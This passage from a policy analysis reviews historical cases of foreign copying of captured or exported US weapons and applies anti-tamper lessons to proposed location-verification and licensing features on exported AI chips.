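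| RQ-170 drone | Iran obtained one in 2011 | How much of its technology Iran recovered | Lost after the policy began |
| Javelin and Stinger missiles | Russian forces captured some in Ukraine | Whether Iran received and copied them | The original designs are older, but individual missiles may be newer |
| Weapons used against Iran in 2025 and 2026 | Wreckage has landed in the war zone | Whether Iran is learning anything useful from it | Varies |

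### The Soviet Sidewinder

In 1958, Taiwan became the first foreign country to receive the AIM-9 Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, according to TWZ's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. That September, Taiwanese pilots used it to shoot down at least four Chinese fighters in one engagement, as Young (2021) recounts in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*. The Soviet Union later copied the version used in that battle, the AIM-9B, to produce the K-13.

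Accounts differ on how Soviet engineers copied the missile. Huber and Scott write that the engineers acquired the technology and quickly reverse-engineered it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so faithfully that the K-13 had the same part numbers. Those numbers could have come from either plans or hardware, since manufacturers often mark them on parts as well as on drawings. The engineers could also have used both.

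Anti-tamper protection in a weapon does not stop anyone from copying it from stolen drawings. By 1965, according to Young, many NATO countries had started their own Sidewinder production lines, so spies had many factories they could target.

Encryption would not have helped much either, because the early Sidewinder had no software worth encrypting. The U.S. Navy did not use solid-state electronics throughout the missile until the AIM-9H, after the first phase of the Vietnam air war. The AIM-9M, an upgrade that the services decided on in 1981, added a processor that helped the missile ignore decoys and other interference. Modern anti-tamper protection is meant for components like that processor. For the AIM-9B, only physical measures such as coatings or self-destructing parts could have slowed the Soviets down.

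The Soviets later got a newer Sidewinder from an agent named Ramminger, who sent it to Moscow by air. EurAsian Times reports that the airline first sent the box to the wrong destination, and that Moscow obtained the missile for $79.25. In 1974 the Soviet Union introduced the R-13M, which looked almost exactly like the AIM-9E. The resemblance is good evidence that the theft was useful, although missiles that look the same can have different electronics.

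Young puts the Sidewinder's success rate at about 60 percent in tests and early combat in Vietnam, but only about 10 to 15 percent by the end of the 1965–68 bombing campaign. These leaks could seem to explain the drop. North Vietnam's air force knew the missile's full specifications through Soviet espionage, and its pilots often escaped by turning out of the missile's reach when they saw a launch.

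But Young also describes problems that the Americans created themselves. Pilots fired from positions where the missile could not work, ground crews mishandled and damaged missiles, and the seeker confused enemy aircraft with hot ground. In 1972 the Navy had much better results than the Air Force against the same opponent. The Navy had trained its crews to use the missile properly and had a more reliable version of it. The leak may well have contributed to the poor results of the 1960s, but nobody can calculate how much from the success rates.

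The Soviet K-13 was a copy of an American missile that had been good in 1958, and it shared many of that missile's limitations. The United States eventually regained its lead with the AIM-9L, which entered production in 1976 and could hit an aircraft from any direction, including head-on. In 1981 a Libyan pilot fired a K-13 head-on at an American fighter and missed, and two AIM-9Ls destroyed both Libyan aircraft within two minutes. A year later, Israeli pilots using the AIM-9L had an 85 percent success rate against a Syrian air force equipped with K-13s.

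### Iran's copies

The United States armed Iran until the 1979 revolution, and the new government kept the weapons, including the TOW, a guided anti-tank missile. Iran reverse-engineered the TOW to make the Toophan, according to the CNN report *Russia has been sending some US-provided weapons captured in Ukraine to Iran* (Bertrand, 2023). Bertrand dates the reverse-engineering to the 1970s, so it may have begun before the revolution.

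Jonathan Lord, a Middle East specialist at the Center for a New American Security, told CNN that the Toophan was a "near-perfect replica" and that Iran had passed it on to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. These groups never bought American missiles or promised to protect them, and American inspectors have no right to visit their storage sites.

Iran was ideally placed to copy the TOW. It had working missiles and soldiers who knew how to use them, and after the revolution it no longer had to worry about losing American support. The same could happen with a missile built for export today if its owner changed sides 12 years into a 25-year service life. This is a strong reason to plan for export-level exposure even when the first buyer is a close ally.

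According to Bertrand, Iran intercepted an RQ-170 Sentinel drone in 2011 and used it to develop its own drone, which Israel shot down in 2018 after it entered Israeli airspace. The RQ-170 is a more relevant case than the Sidewinder or the TOW because it was lost 12 years after the anti-tamper policy began. Its developers could have used anti-tamper techniques, but whether they did is not public.

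The Iranian drone's flight does not establish that Iran defeated any anti-tamper techniques. Engineers can measure a captured drone's wings even if its chips have protective coatings, so Iran could have copied the shape and installed its own engine, computer and radio. The most sensitive parts of a surveillance drone may be its sensors, software and radar-absorbing materials, and a copy can fly without reproducing them.

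### The accusation against Pakistan

The Harpoon case involves alteration rather than copying. The fullest account is an August 2009 New York Times article, preserved in an email that the government released as the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Accuses Pakistan of Altering Missiles* (2015).

American intelligence agencies detected a missile test on April 23, 2009, that Pakistan never announced. Officials suspected that Pakistan had modified Harpoon anti-ship missiles from the 1980s to hit targets on land. This would have violated the Arms Export Control Act. The United States protested privately to Pakistan's prime minister in late June. It also accused Pakistan of modifying American P-3C patrol aircraft for land attack.

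Pakistan's Foreign Ministry "categorically rejected" the report, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Time reported that Pakistani officials insisted Pakistan had built the new missile itself. Robert Hewson, who edited a reference work on air-launched weapons, also doubted the accusation. He told the Times that the Harpoon had too little range for a land-attack missile and that Pakistan already had more modern ones.

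A State Department spokesman confirmed that Pakistan had agreed in principle to let Americans inspect its Harpoons for possible modifications (Rediff, 2009). The results do not appear to be public.

If inspectors had found every Harpoon present and unaltered, apart from those Pakistan could show it had fired, the accusation that Pakistan had modified them would have been hard to sustain. But the inspection would not have ruled out that Pakistan had studied a Harpoon and used what it learned to build a new missile, because that missile would not have been on the list of American ones.

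Inspectors would also have needed an accurate list of the missiles. A DSCA spokesman told the Times that the United States had supplied 165 Harpoons in total, including 37 older ones delivered from 1985 to 1988. Rediff reported that all 165 arrived in that period. The DSCA's figures are more credible because it administers foreign military sales. By its count, the missiles under suspicion were a small part of the total.

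The story spread widely, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In December 2009, India's foreign minister was still citing media reports in a written answer to the Lok Sabha, *Illegal Modification of Weapons by Pakistan*. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* carried the Times story. Neither document is an independent source for what happened to the missiles.

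Modern anti-tamper protection might have made a software change harder. A missile with authenticated start-up would reject new targeting software that lacked the manufacturer's signature. But the owner might still be able to replace the missile's computer, which would produce a modified missile without revealing the original software.

### Weapons captured since 2022

Ukraine has received thousands of Western weapons and has had to abandon some while retreating. In March 2023, four unnamed sources told Bertrand that Russian forces had seized several American Javelin anti-tank missiles and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. They said Russia had flown many of these to Iran, where the United States expected engineers to try to copy them.

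American officials have confirmed only part of this account on the record. The State Department had already said that capture by pro-Russian forces was the main way weapons were being diverted from Ukraine. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, told lawmakers that the Russians had captured some systems, though not in large numbers. The account of the flights to Iran depends on the unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether Iran had copied anything. The Jamestown Foundation's *Captured Weapons in Ukraine Pose Windfall for Iranian Defense Industry* also says Russia "allegedly" sent the missiles. Iran's mission to the United Nations replied that Iran was neutral in the war, which did not directly answer the report.

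Small losses offer little reassurance with this kind of weapon, because a laboratory may need only a few examples. Ukraine's practice of reporting losses to the Pentagon is more helpful, because engineers who know which version of a missile was lost can work out which secrets are at risk and whether a software update would protect the remaining missiles. However, officials acknowledged that the losses were hard to track.

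In November 2026, Ali Balali, an adviser to the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed that Iranian experts were reverse-engineering equipment captured in fighting with the United States. Press TV's *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026) reported the claim first, and Sputnik's *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026) followed six days later. Iran owns Press TV and Russia owns Sputnik, and both outlets relied on Balali for the claim. Iran has reasons to exaggerate, since the claim impresses its own public and might worry American commanders.

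It is easier to confirm that American weapons have come down where Iran could recover them. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage as the clearest evidence yet that American forces were using ADM-160 decoys there. A decoy diverts air defenses from real aircraft. Its users don't expect to get it back, so its designers have to assume that an enemy will collect the pieces.

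Tribunnews' *Iran Temukan Hulu Ledak Tomahawk Utuh di Teheran* (June 2026) also reports a mostly intact Tomahawk cruise missile near Tehran. Tribunnews is an Indonesian outlet far from the events, so the report needs better confirmation. If the report is accurate and the missile's electronics survived, it would be much more useful to Iran than scattered wreckage.

Ukraine has been unusually open about its study of captured weapons. In June 2026 it launched TrophyLab, a platform for sharing captured Russian equipment with its allies. Höller (2026) reported in *Ukraine launches 'TrophyLab' platform to share captured Russian weapons with allies* that the items available for study included a Kinzhal hypersonic missile and a T-90M tank. Chapple reported in *Trophylab* that 376 foreign companies and agencies had access by October.

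TrophyLab also offers equipment for "destructive testing". Russia and Iran could share American weapons in the same way, with less publicity. A threat assessment that considers only the country that captured a missile could therefore underestimate the skill of whoever eventually opens it.

### What old cases can and can't show

The Sidewinder and the TOW are a useful baseline because they show what foreign engineers could do with American missiles designed before the anti-tamper program. They also show that copying a missile does not necessarily require the most advanced industry in the world.

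The known cases of capture and copying aren't enough to determine how much difference anti-tamper protection would have made, because that would require comparing similar weapons, with and without protection, in the hands of similar laboratories. The older missiles were also simpler than modern ones. A copier could learn a great deal from their mechanical parts, while much of a modern missile's advantage may be in its software. This makes modern missiles harder to copy by measuring parts, but one successful attack on a processor can reveal a great deal.

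Battlefield cases are relevant to exports because a laboratory has to get past the same coating, enclosure and key storage whether its government bought the missile or found it in a field. If a captured missile's protection fails, exported missiles with the same protection are vulnerable too.

The reverse does not follow. Protection that holds on a single crashed missile might still fail against a buyer with 1,000 working ones.

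### Why few public failures prove little

None of these cases includes public confirmation that a foreign laboratory defeated a particular anti-tamper protection. This lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that the protection works, since a successful laboratory would keep its success secret.

Most of the known cases involve copies, which are relatively easy to notice because someone may photograph a copied missile in a parade or recover it from a battlefield. A countermeasure may do more harm, but it can stay hidden inside a jammer until a war, so the public evidence is weakest for countermeasures.

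Copies also take years to appear. Iran obtained the RQ-170 in 2011, and the drone that Israel shot down flew in 2018. If a Javelin captured in 2022 took equally long to copy, the copy would not appear until 2029. The absence of an Iranian copy of the Javelin in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the missile's technology is safe.

Successful protection is at least as hard to see. A laboratory that spends three years on a processor and gets nothing has no reason to announce it. If American intelligence learned of the laboratory's failure, announcing it could expose a spy and tell the laboratory that its methods were wrong. The policy of keeping anti-tamper details secret would also make even a clear success hard to publicize. A list of public cases will therefore contain some failures of protection and almost no successes, however good the program is.

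### Why capture does not always mean loss

It would be equally wrong to count every captured weapon as lost technology. Huber and Scott's rule is to usually assume that a lost system is compromised. This makes sense for a commander deciding whether to rely on the remaining missiles, because trusting a compromised missile could get people killed. It is a poor rule for judging whether anti-tamper protection works, because it assumes in advance that the protection failed.

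A capture does lasting harm only if the critical component survives and reaches people with the right skills, and they defeat its protection while the secret is still valuable.

Suppose each captured copy of the hypothetical missile has a 25 percent chance of reaching a capable laboratory with its processor intact, and the laboratory has a 40 percent chance of defeating this type of protection in time. A single capture then gives the enemy a 10 percent chance of getting the algorithm. The table shows how this chance changes with more captures.

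| Missiles captured | Chance that at least one intact processor reaches the laboratory | Chance that the enemy gets the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 76% | 31% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 40% |

The enemy is soon almost certain to have a working processor, but its chance of defeating the protection levels off at 40 percent. All the missiles have the same protection, so a laboratory that lacks the skill to defeat it on the fifth missile may also fail on the thirtieth. The real limit would be somewhat higher because extra samples let the laboratory take more risks.

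If the missiles had no protection and the laboratory could always extract the algorithm from an intact processor, 30 captures would almost certainly expose the algorithm. The program that lost about 30 unprotected systems was therefore in a very poor position, although GAO did not report that anyone had exploited them.

A recovered copy can provide better evidence of what an adversary learned than the capture of the original alone. If American or allied engineers recovered an Iranian drone or missile, they could check which parts matched the original and which Iran had replaced. A drone with the RQ-170's shape but ordinary commercial electronics would suggest that Iran had learned little from the original's processors or could not manufacture them. If the drone contained the same unusual algorithm as the original, the secret would almost certainly have leaked, but the engineers would still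 have to find out whether it came from the captured RQ-170, a spy or a stolen file.

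## Applying the procedure to governance features on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but it has little control over a chip that someone resells abroad. Several proposals would build some of that control into the chip itself, through governance features that report or limit how the owner uses it. Like anti-tamper protection on an exported missile, these features would have to withstand tampering by an owner who has the hardware in a lab and plenty of time.

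Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### What the features would do

Two reports from January 2024 set out most of the options. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that many chips already had much of the necessary circuitry, but that it needed hardening against determined attackers. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp and colleagues at RAND studied licenses that let a chip do a set amount of work before the owner must renew them. They also considered limiting fast connections to a fixed group of chips, so that an owner couldn't combine thousands into a supercomputer.

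Usage reporting is less restrictive. A chip could record how much computing it has done, which might help a regulator notice a large AI training run.

Location verification would show regulators roughly where a chip is. In the leading method, a trusted computer called a landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fiber within 1 millisecond is at most about 100 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

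If someone moves a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, a signal's round trip between the chip and a landmark in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, and would take about 17 even by direct radio link. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the policy institute IAPS, concluded that timing signals this way would be harder to fake than GPS and, though much less precise, precise enough for export controls.

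Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool's estimated accuracy is about 20 miles at best. A signal covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays affect the result. The tool can tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen, but not which building it is in.

The 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees propose putting a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check the chip's work against rules that the parties can update. Anyone could inspect the design.

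### The law and the products in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring any of these features, but it is close to passing one on location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July 2026 they moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

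On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding the chip measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to be included. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

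*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a periodic inspection of the buyer's site. Its purpose is to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, so a license that slows or stops the chip would go well beyond that purpose.

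NVIDIA, the leading AI chip maker, already has a tool for checking chip location, called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States, but gave no start date. Customers can use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The tool uses data from the server and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

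Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved into China in two years. Running it is voluntary, so it helps honest customers prove where their chips are, but smugglers will not use it. A regulator could still investigate chips that should be reporting and are not.

### What the owner must not read or change

Suppose a company exports 500,000 units of an AI chip over two years at $40,000 each, and each unit stays useful for five years. The chip responds to location checks and needs a new signed license every 30 days. Without one, it slows to a tenth of its normal speed. The license raises the hardest questions about whether anti-tamper methods used in weapons would also work for chips.

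The designers of the hypothetical AI chip have to determine what its owner must not be able to read or change. The Defense Department's rules for choosing what to protect are not much help, because they cover technology that gives U.S. forces an advantage and exclude encryption and unmodified commercial products. Under those rules, the chip might need no protection.

| Item | Must it stay secret? | What the owner could do after defeating its protection |
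|---|---|---|
| The chip's private key | Yes | Answer location checks from a small computer in the approved country |
| Firmware that runs the checks | No | Install a version that skips them |
| Public key that verifies licenses | No | Substitute another key and sign their own licenses |
| Clock or counter | No | Keep using an expired license |
| Limiting circuit | No | Run at full speed without a license |
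| License issuer's private key, kept off the chip | Yes | Issue valid licenses for every chip |

Only the two private keys have to stay secret. Everything else in the table can be public, as long as the owner can't change or bypass it. Protection on an exported missile mostly has to keep information secret, so it has failed once a laboratory reads the algorithm, even if the missile never flies again. Protection on the chip, by contrast, has to keep constraining the owner for as long as the chip runs.

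A smuggler has a harder job than a laboratory studying missiles in one respect, because the smuggler needs working chips, while the laboratory can ruin several missiles to recover one algorithm. An attack that destroys half the chips wastes half the money spent on them, unless it reveals a method that is safe to use on the rest.

### One chip or all of them

How much an attacker gains from breaching one chip depends heavily on how the company assigns keys. If all 500,000 chips share a private key, anyone who extracts it from one chip can answer location checks for all of them. If each chip has its own random key, an extracted key works only for the chip it came from. Calculating each chip's key from a master secret stored in every chip would be a poor compromise, because extracting that secret from one chip could reveal every key.

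Suppose a smuggler has 10,000 of the chips, and developing the first successful attack costs $10 million. The table shows what happens in three cases.

| Weakness | Extra cost for each chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Almost nothing | $1,000 |
| Separate keys, each needing laboratory work | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Separate keys, but a software flaw lets the owner skip the checks | $10 | $1,010 |

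An attack that costs $21,000 a chip adds more than half to the purchase price and may not be worthwhile, but one that costs $1,000 a chip is a minor business expense. Separate keys are therefore essential, though a flaw in the shared firmware can remove nearly all of their benefit.

Chip evaluators need to know both how hard an attack is to find and how hard it is to repeat. The smart card scoring method is therefore a better model than most of what the weapons program has published.

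Separate keys also make it easier to recover from a breach. If a regulator learns that someone has stolen one chip's key, it can reject that key while affecting only one customer. Rejecting a shared key would cut off every honest owner too.

### Exposure and the delay required

Designers of AI chips don't have to estimate how likely an adversary is to obtain their hardware, as a weapons program does, because adversaries will get as many chips as they can afford. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted NVIDIA chips that likely reached China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, among other routes. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) treats the methods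 and scale of the smuggling as questions the hearing left open.

As with weapons, the goal is to delay an attacker. An attacker could buy one of the first chips and start work immediately. The last chips go on sale two years later and stay useful for another five, so the protection would have to last seven years to constrain every chip for its whole useful life, compared with ten years for the missile's algorithm.

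Partial success is also more useful with chips. Three years of protection would constrain the first chips while they were most valuable, before newer models outclassed them. The company could then improve the protection in later chips, whereas an ally that receives 1,000 missiles at once gets the same protection in all of them.

### Cost, and why early design matters

The only public figure for the production cost of anti-tamper protection is $3,372 per unit in about 2003, or roughly $6,100 after general inflation of about 80 percent. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a reported shipment of more than 8,000 chips smuggled to Russia, worth $300 million, or at most $37,500 each, which gives a rough guide to current chip prices. The inflation-adjusted cost would be about 15 percent of the invented chip's $40,000 price.

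That comparison shows only that weapon-style protection would be a noticeable expense. The $3,372 was an estimate, and the weapon's price is unknown, so the protection's share of that price is also unknown. Consumer inflation is a poor guide to electronics prices, and the smuggled chips' price may include servers or a markup.

Volume matters more than any of these. At $6,100 each, protecting 500,000 chips would cost about $3 billion, so a chip maker would look for something much cheaper. The chip maker could also spread the development cost over far more units. The weapon's contract for design, installation and testing was $12.5 million, or about $22.5 million in today's dollars. That comes to $22,500 each for 1,000 missiles, or $45 each for 500,000 chips.

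The lesson about designing protection early applies strongly to chips, because engineers can change firmware after a sale but can't add a circuit to a finished chip. The Chip Security Act's one-year deadline would leave little time for new hardware, and the March text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that regulators could introduce in about a year. Stronger enclosures would have to wait for a later generation of chips, and designers would need to start work on them before knowing whether any law would require them.

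### Layers in a data center

A data center has steady power, so the drawbacks of battery-backed sensors matter less than in a missile. But a leading AI chip gives off about a kilowatt of heat and exchanges huge amounts of data with neighboring chips. An enclosure has to let the heat and data through without giving an attacker a way in.

A 30-day license gives AI chips a layer of protection that missiles lack. A smuggled chip that never contacts the issuer slows down within 30 days, even if its sensors detect no tampering. A 1-day license would give smugglers less time at full speed, but a failure at the issuer could then slow every customer's chips by the next day. If honest owners renew their 30-day licenses daily, the issuer has about 29 days to fix a failure.

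The license does not protect against an owner who bypasses the limiting circuit or alters the clock. As with the missile's unprotected maintenance port, the chip's protections delay an owner only for as long as the quickest way around them takes.

Permanent erasure would be an expensive response. At a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per 1,000 chip-years, 500,000 chips would have 2,500 false alarms in five years. If each false alarm destroyed a chip, customers would lose about $100 million of hardware at the original price. Slowing the chip until someone checks it would cost much less and still deny a smuggler most of the chip's value.

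### Testing that outsiders can repeat

The Pentagon's Executive Agent can delay a missile shipment if the missile's anti-tamper protection fails its tests. AI chips have no equivalent office, and a chip maker that tests its own governance feature would have the same reasons as a weapons program to prefer easy tests. An independent laboratory could buy 50 of the hypothetical chips for $2 million, spend a year attacking them and publish whether it succeeded.

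Publishing the design of a missile's protections would be risky, but secrecy offers less protection when 500,000 copies of a chip are on the market. Chip buyers may also insist on seeing the design. A foreign government can accept a missile whose protections it can't examine, because it mainly needs the missile to work, but a cloud company runs its customers' data through a chip and will want to know that a governance feature can't read that data.

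Inspectors could also measure how well location checks on chips work by visiting a random sample. If they visited 300 randomly chosen chips that had passed the checks and found all of them in place, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the chips passing the checks were somewhere else. The weapons program has no similar way to learn whether a foreign laboratory has read a missile's algorithm.

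### Export conditions and upkeep

The U.S. government signs a contract with each foreign government that buys its missiles. But an AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and two cloud companies before anyone uses it, and its last owner may have made no commitments to the United States. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. This organization could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The report also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

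As introduced, the Chip Security Act would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that new Commerce Department rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A regulator could require a working location check as a condition of such a license.

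Inspections would still be necessary, because a chip that stops reporting might be broken, in storage or smuggled to China. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" visits, which owners could prepare for, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is fair, because a company that knows the date could borrow chips to fill its racks, though checking serial numbers would make that harder.

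Protection is in some ways easier to maintain on AI chips than on missiles. The company can send new firmware to most of its chips over a network in days, while a depot may need years to update a fleet of missiles. But the update system becomes a target, since anyone who can sign firmware can switch off the checks.

Designers also need to plan for the end of the chip's useful life. Leftover protection on an old missile does little harm if it never triggers. But an old chip that still needs a license every 30 days will slow down if the issuer goes out of business, even if the government lifted its restrictions years earlier. A sensible design would include a date when the license requirement ends, or a way for the issuer to remove it permanently.

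### The case for chip features and the objections

Supporters of location checks start from the government's limited ability to track exported chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bureau also has few staff to trace shipments across many countries and companies. A location check could show investigators which warehouse to visit first.

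Existing methods can help, but they cover less than a key inside the chip, which stays with it through later sales. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that U.S. authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments they considered high-risk. A tracker in the box is useful only until someone unpacks the chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

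NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable and the claim of infeasibility less so. It doesn't answer the "untested" part of the objection, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail against an owner who attacks the chip. Public evidence on commercial protected hardware gives good reason to expect physical attacks to succeed.

CSET's researchers take that problem seriously but still think location checks could be useful. They favor delay-based checks backed by physical inspections, at a cost they call "feasible but non-trivial". They expect the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, which is easier to defend than a promise to stop smuggling. They also warn that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention, and they would let companies try different approaches before BIS decides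 whether to mandate one.

A stronger objection is that these features could make chips less secure. In August 2025 NVIDIA said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Supporters can reply that a location check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, since the chip signs a random number and the design can be public. That reply is much weaker for licenses, because an attacker who kept the issuer offline for a month could slow all 500,000 chips in the invented example, including those in hospitals and allied governments. Longer licenses and several independent issuers would reduce this danger but also weaken the restriction.

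Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the separate problem that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article is right, and location checks can't solve this problem. They address physical smuggling, while the government's new remote access rules address who uses the chips. Usage reporting might reveal more about the user, but only by collecting information that legitimate customers have good reasons to keep private.

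Foreign buyers might also decide that American chips are not worth the trouble. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were already adding work for honest customers and could end up "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Buyers like his may accept a location check in exchange for faster access to chips. They would be much less willing to accept a license that lets someone in another country slow those chips down, and so would a government that expects to disagree with Washington within the next five years.
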